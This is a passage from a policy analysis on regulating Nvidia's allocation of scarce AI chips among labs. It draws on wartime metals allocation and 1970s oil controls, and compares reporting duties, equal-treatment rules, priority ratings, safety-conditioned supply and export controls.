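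Nvidia runs the least legal risk if it acts alone. In the United States, a published policy of not supplying developers that fail an independent safety test would plausibly justify a refusal, but it might not be enough in Europe. In *Hilti v. Commission* (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns argued that it had tried to keep customers from using other companies' nails because those nails were dangerous. The court replied that a dominant company should take such concerns to the authorities instead of acting on them itself. Unlike Hilti, which was protecting its own nail sales, Nvidia has no frontier lab to protect, though it owns shares in several.

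None of these problems arises when a government decides whom Nvidia may supply. US export controls already do this for Chinese labs, and Nvidia can comply without making any agreement with its customers or their competitors.

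## What can regulators learn from how scarce chips are allocated?

No government tells Nvidia how to divide its chips among American labs, but the United States has taken over the allocation of other scarce goods, including metals in the Second World War and oil from 1973 to 1981. Economists have studied the results of both programs.

### Metals in the Second World War

At first, officials rated military contracts by importance, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated ones first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how "priorities inflation" ruined this system. Officials gave their own contracts the top rating, A-1, so that nobody could blame them for delays, and contractors passed the rating on to their suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added higher ones.

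A year later the government announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which allocated quantities instead of assigning ratings. It covered steel, copper and aluminum, though the War Production Board's instructions, *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), allowed officials to add other materials. Seven agencies, including the War Department and the Navy, estimated how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared these estimates with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency divided it among its main contractors, who passed some on to their suppliers. Each share came with a number that worked like a ration ticket at the mill. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

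The agencies estimated their needs from bills of materials, which listed how much metal went into one unit of each product. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* describes how these bills moved up from the smallest subcontractors and allotments moved back down. Steel alone came in 23 categories. The Board's staff had grown from 6,000 to 18,000 in the first half of 1942, before the plan existed.

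For the fourth quarter of 1943, the agencies still requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million tons, about 10 percent more than the expected supply. Yet in the third quarter the agencies had passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel in their allotments. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that the metals were no longer very scarce, since people rarely leave valuable ration tickets unused.

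Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the plan came too late to explain why munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943, an increase historians had long credited to it. Monthly figures show that output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Because the plan came so late, it is also unclear how well it would have worked in a longer shortage. Gropman notes that under wartime controls in general, about 100 large companies received most of the contracts, while many small firms went bankrupt because they could not get raw materials.

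A similar plan for accelerators would need less paperwork, because Nvidia supplies most of them and five hyperscalers buy more than half of its output. But officials would have no independent way to check a lab's request, because there is no equivalent of the bill of materials that shows how much steel goes into a tank. A lab can nearly always use more chips to train a better model.

### Oil after 1973

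Congress chose a rule for oil that required much less information. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-159* (1973), the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, based allocations on what companies had received in 1972. As far as practicable, independent refiners and dealers were to get at least that amount, but if national supply fell below its 1972 level, each company's amount fell in proportion. The president could adjust the amounts for companies that had entered the market or expanded since then.

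To allocate fuel, officials mainly needed past sales records and a figure for current supply, but the exceptions multiplied. Farmers and emergency services, for instance, got all they needed before other customers got anything. The price rules also grew, from separate limits for "old" and "new" oil to eleven categories by 1979, according to the economics website Econlib.

Allocating AI chips by each lab's share of purchases in a base year would work badly because labs grow at different rates. Suppose lab A bought 80 chips in the base year and lab B bought 20, and supply has since doubled. Base-year shares would give A 160 chips and B 40. If each lab now needs 120, A has 40 to spare and B is 80 short. A could rent its spare chips to B, but it would then earn money from B's shortage, which the rule had made worse.

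Gasoline allocation went wrong in a similar way. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) uses a motoring association's survey from February 1974, when the United States had about 9 percent less gasoline than usual. More than 90 percent of the filling stations surveyed in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting purchases, while Idaho, Montana and Wyoming reported no problems.

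The paper's explanation is that a seller who must charge the same price everywhere earns the same revenue wherever it ships. If delivery to one town costs a cent less than to another, the seller fills all of the first town's orders before sending anything to the second. In a free market, the price in the second town would rise until shipping there was more profitable. Albrecht and colleagues estimate that sending gasoline to the wrong places cost consumers between 1 and 9 times as much as the overall shortage did. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the drivers who went without gasoline would have paid for it.

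City drivers in California waited longer for gasoline than rural drivers did, and *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets* (Frech and Lee, 1987) treated that difference as a loss in itself. *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989) estimated that the time and effort drivers spent getting cheap gasoline were worth 116 percent of what the low price saved them.

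After the Iranian revolution in 1979, U.S. officials made a gasoline shortage worse. Verleger (1979), in *The U.S. Petroleum Crisis of 1979*, found that they had ordered the fifteen largest refiners to sell crude oil to smaller ones, many of which could make little or no gasoline from it. He put the loss at 50,000 to 100,000 barrels of gasoline a day, or roughly 1 percent of supply. Officials also urged refiners to build up stocks, and the change in stocks more than accounted for the drop in deliveries of refined products that spring. A regulator could make the same mistake with chips by sending them to labs that lack the power, networking or engineers to use them well.

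Erfle, Pound and Kalt (1981), in *U.S. Markets During World Oil Supply Crises*, found that in 1979 only gasoline, which was still under price and allocation controls, ran short. Diesel and heating oil, which the government had already freed from controls, remained available. This comparison probably makes controls look somewhat worse than they were because, as Verleger reports, officials were pressing refiners to stock heating oil, some of which was made at the expense of gasoline.

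Congress meant the allocation rules to expire in February 1975. They lasted until a presidential order in early 1981, and several programs continued until the end of March, according to *After the EPAA* (1981).

### Options for regulating Nvidia's allocation

The mildest option is for Nvidia to confidentially give a regulator the date and size of each large order and delivery, so that the regulator could check whether Nvidia keeps to the queue Huang describes. The Federal Trade Commission can already order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of anything, as it did for its study of AI partnerships.

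Reporting could fail if the regulator relied on buyers' forecasts, which they can inflate as easily as the wartime agencies inflated their claims. Leaks are also a danger, because a lab that learned how many chips its rivals were about to receive could coordinate with them, or might cut corners on safety if it saw that its lead was small. The 1973 law offers a partial solution. It required monthly reports to Congress on the market shares of whole classes of dealer, so the reports did not have to expose any one company.

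A duty to treat similar buyers equally would go further. If two buyers ordered the same system on the same day for equally ready sites, Nvidia would have to give both the same delivery date or fill the same fraction of each order. This could help developers without a powerful investor. Jing worries especially about nonprofit and open-source groups such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI.

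Deciding which buyers are alike is hard. A hyperscaler that pays promptly and a neocloud that needs a loan guarantee would get different terms in any industry. If the duty ignored such differences, Nvidia could no longer support the neoclouds that compete with hyperscalers, but if it allowed for all of them, Nvidia could usually find one to justify what it wanted to do.

Requiring equal treatment could also raise prices after the shortage ends. A seller that can make secret deals can't convince labs that it will limit supply. A law guaranteeing every lab identical terms would make that promise credible and let the seller charge the full monopoly price. A safer rule would require equal treatment on delivery dates during a shortage and leave prices open to negotiation.

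Regulators could instead try to keep Nvidia's investments from influencing its deliveries. One way is to separate the staff who manage the investments from those who schedule deliveries, and have an outside monitor check that they stay separate. But both groups would still answer to a chief executive who knows what Nvidia owns and can decide which customers' forecasts to believe.

A limit on Nvidia's stakes in labs would weaken its motive to favor them, because Nvidia gains less from favoring a lab if it owns less of that lab. The limit would have to cover guarantees as well as shares, since a guarantee like the one for OpenAI's Ohio site also gives Nvidia a reason to favor a lab. But a strict limit on guarantees would make it harder for neoclouds to borrow, which would help the hyperscalers.

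Competition authorities can attach conditions when they approve a merger, as China did when Nvidia bought Mellanox. The US Justice Department could seek promises before it lets Nvidia buy Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but those promises would have to address harm that the purchase might cause. Nvidia could promise to keep the site open to other companies' chips, but a promise to deliver accelerators fairly has much less to do with the site. Authorities also need a merger to attach these conditions to. Nvidia got Groq's technology through a license, and strict conditions would give it more reason to structure its next deal the same way.

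Priority ratings would let the government move chosen orders to the front of Nvidia's queue. The Defense Production Act of 1950 created the legal basis for such ratings in the United States. A few ratings do little harm to other customers. If customers want 200 units, Nvidia can deliver 175, and 20 units are rated, Nvidia can still fill 86 percent of the other orders. If 150 are rated, it can fill only half of the rest, and if every order is rated, the ratings no longer give any order priority. The wartime experience suggests that officials would find it hard to stop at 20, and in deciding which orders to rate they would also be choosing which lab leads the race.

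A government could also make supply depend on a lab's safety practices. Unlike Huang's vague threat to cut off irresponsible developers, a law could specify the tests, name the evaluators and provide for appeals. The condition would have to apply beyond the chips' first buyer, as the allotment numbers followed orders for steel, so that cloud providers could rent large clusters only to labs that had passed the tests. It would also have to cover custom chips, or Google could avoid it by using its own.

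Fines or limits on a lab would take effect sooner than cutting off its chips, so a cutoff is more useful as a backup penalty. Expensive tests could also protect the leading labs from smaller competitors. A $50 million evaluation would cost Anthropic about as much as half a day's rent under its SpaceX contracts at the full rate, but a small developer might be unable to pay for it.

### US-first sales and remote access

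So far, US rules on chip allocation have been about countries more than labs. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have put US buyers ahead of foreign ones, but it never became law. Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove it from that year's defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

A rule that put US buyers ahead of only Chinese customers would do little for American labs today. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in the latest quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue. Putting US buyers ahead of customers in every other country would free many more chips, but it wouldn't determine which US buyers got them, and hyperscalers could take them all.

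Banks is now promoting the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders want to include it and two other export-control bills in this year's defense bill. One of the others, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Chinese government had already denounced the plan to include the bills by July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last committee chairman whose approval the leaders needed agreed on 3 December, but Congress has not yet passed the package.

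The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access in mid-November (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Since 19 November, the rule has required a license for advanced chips that go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the government had finished considering public comments, and the details may change.

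This rule matters for allocation generally because it depends on who uses the chips as well as who buys them. Any attempt to share chips fairly among labs, or to withhold them from unsafe ones, would need the same kind of information and would be open to the same evasion. For example, if a limit applied to anyone renting more than 10,000 chips from one provider, a lab could rent 9,000 from each of five providers, and none of them would know the total.

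### Should regulators want more labs or fewer?

Competition authorities generally want many independent companies. A safety regulator that hopes for a voluntary slowdown may want few, because a small group can keep an agreement more easily. For equal labs, and with the earlier assumption that a cheating lab takes the whole gain for a year, the two aims compare like this:

| Labs | Concentration index | Lowest discount factor at which an agreement holds |
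|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

Suppose every lab values a dollar received next year at 70 cents today. Three labs could then keep an agreement to slow down, but five could not. If a regulator let two of the five fail, the remaining three could keep such an agreement, but they would also have more power over customers and governments. They could agree to raise prices as easily as to slow down, and an outsider might struggle to tell which they were doing.

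A legal penalty can also sustain an agreement, without reducing the number of labs. When five labs share a yearly gain of $100, keeping the agreement is worth about $67 to each, while cheating is worth $100. A fine of more than $33 makes cheating unprofitable if the lab is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is only 50%, the fine must exceed $67. So where a government can enforce limits on every lab, it has little reason to accept more concentration for the sake of an agreement. Fines would fail only in the extreme case where a lab expected to win a permanent lead worth more than any penalty.

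The conflict is harder to avoid if legislators do nothing and the labs have to rely on each other. A regulator that evened out the labs' chip supplies in 2027, hoping for a pacing agreement in 2028, would risk making the race more dangerous in the meantime.

Some kinds of cooperation serve both aims. Felstead suggests that labs could share computing power for safety work. Smaller labs could then test their models more thoroughly, and no lab would have to limit what it sells.

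### The case for leaving allocation alone

The oil program is the best historical argument against government allocation. Erfle and colleagues found that the major oil companies charged too little for diesel and heating oil in 1979, even though those prices were not controlled, because politicians and the press had turned public anger against them. Smaller companies charged more, and neither fuel ran short. Similarly, a lab that loses its place in Nvidia's queue can still rent chips from owners such as SpaceX if it has enough money. A regulator that banned such rentals to protect an equal allocation would risk a patchwork like the one of 1974.

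Government programs can also start too late. Even in wartime, the Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to go from announcement to compulsory use. If Congress passed a chip law in July 2027 and officials worked as fast, the law would take effect in March 2028. Nvidia expects supply to remain tight until at least January 2028, so the shortage might be ending by then. Given how long the oil controls lasted, the law could easily remain in force after the shortage ended.

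The shortage of Nvidia chips encourages buyers to find other suppliers, as Anthropic has done with its large orders for custom chips. If a law guaranteed every lab a share of Nvidia's output at Nvidia's price, fewer labs would pay to adapt their software to other chips.

Custom chips may add less to total supply than such orders suggest, because they need the same scarce memory and packaging. Paktechstan, which published Faisal's article, reported in early December that Amazon was in talks with Samsung and SK Hynix over memory for its next AI chip. Until the memory makers expand production, that chip will use some memory that would otherwise have gone into other accelerators. Custom chips would still make labs less dependent on how one company allocates its chips.

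Samsung and Hynix both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices, so Akimitsu goes too far in arguing that antitrust cannot reach these upstream bottlenecks because they are under foreign or state control. But no competition authority can make a new memory factory open within a year, so a regulator dividing up Nvidia's chips would mostly be deciding which buyers get fewer than they need.

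Leaving allocation to the market still requires some preparation. Horwich and Weimer, who wanted a largely free-market response to oil shocks, warned in 1984 that governments would probably not stick to one unless they had planned for it. The preparations they proposed centered on an oil reserve. A reserve of accelerators would soon be obsolete, but a government could prepare to help universities and small developers pay for rented computing power. Erfle and colleagues similarly recommended helping poorer oil consumers with money instead of price controls. Grants for computing power would raise rental prices for everyone else while supply was fixed, but legislators could at least see what they were spending.

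These arguments are strongest against having officials set prices or quantities. They are much weaker against requiring reports or stopping Nvidia from punishing customers who buy competitors' chips. Such punishment would hold back the new supply that the case for patience depends on.

### Which data should a regulator collect first?

A regulator should start with a record of every large order, including when the buyer committed to pay, which system and how many chips it ordered, when its site was ready, and when the chips arrived. Nearly every option above depends on this information.

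With those dates, the regulator could look for cases in which one buyer overtook another without the excuse that Huang's rule allows:

| Buyer | Ordered | Site ready | Chips arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | April | September |
| B | February | August | August |
| C | March | May | July |

If all three ordered the same system, C's delivery ahead of B fits the rule, because B's site was not ready in July. A's long wait does not fit, because A ordered first and had been ready since April but got its chips last. One such case proves little, since A might have lacked some other component. The regulator should check whether Nvidia tends to have no stake in the buyers who are overtaken, or whether those buyers have recently ordered rival chips. It should also look at canceled orders, because a buyer that Nvidia had threatened might cancel before any late delivery appeared in the records.

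Regulators should obtain rental contracts next, starting with those of the largest cloud providers, because the contracts show which labs end up with the chips. Nvidia may soon know more about where its chips are. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require neocloud customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. A chip's location would not show who was renting it, so regulators would still need the contracts.

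Site readiness is the most urgent item to record because it is the easiest to dispute later. Invoices document deliveries, but Nvidia and a disappointed buyer may disagree two years later about whether a building had power and cooling in a given month. A regulator could ask buyers now to file a dated certificate from the grid operator or the builder, before it decides whether to do anything else.
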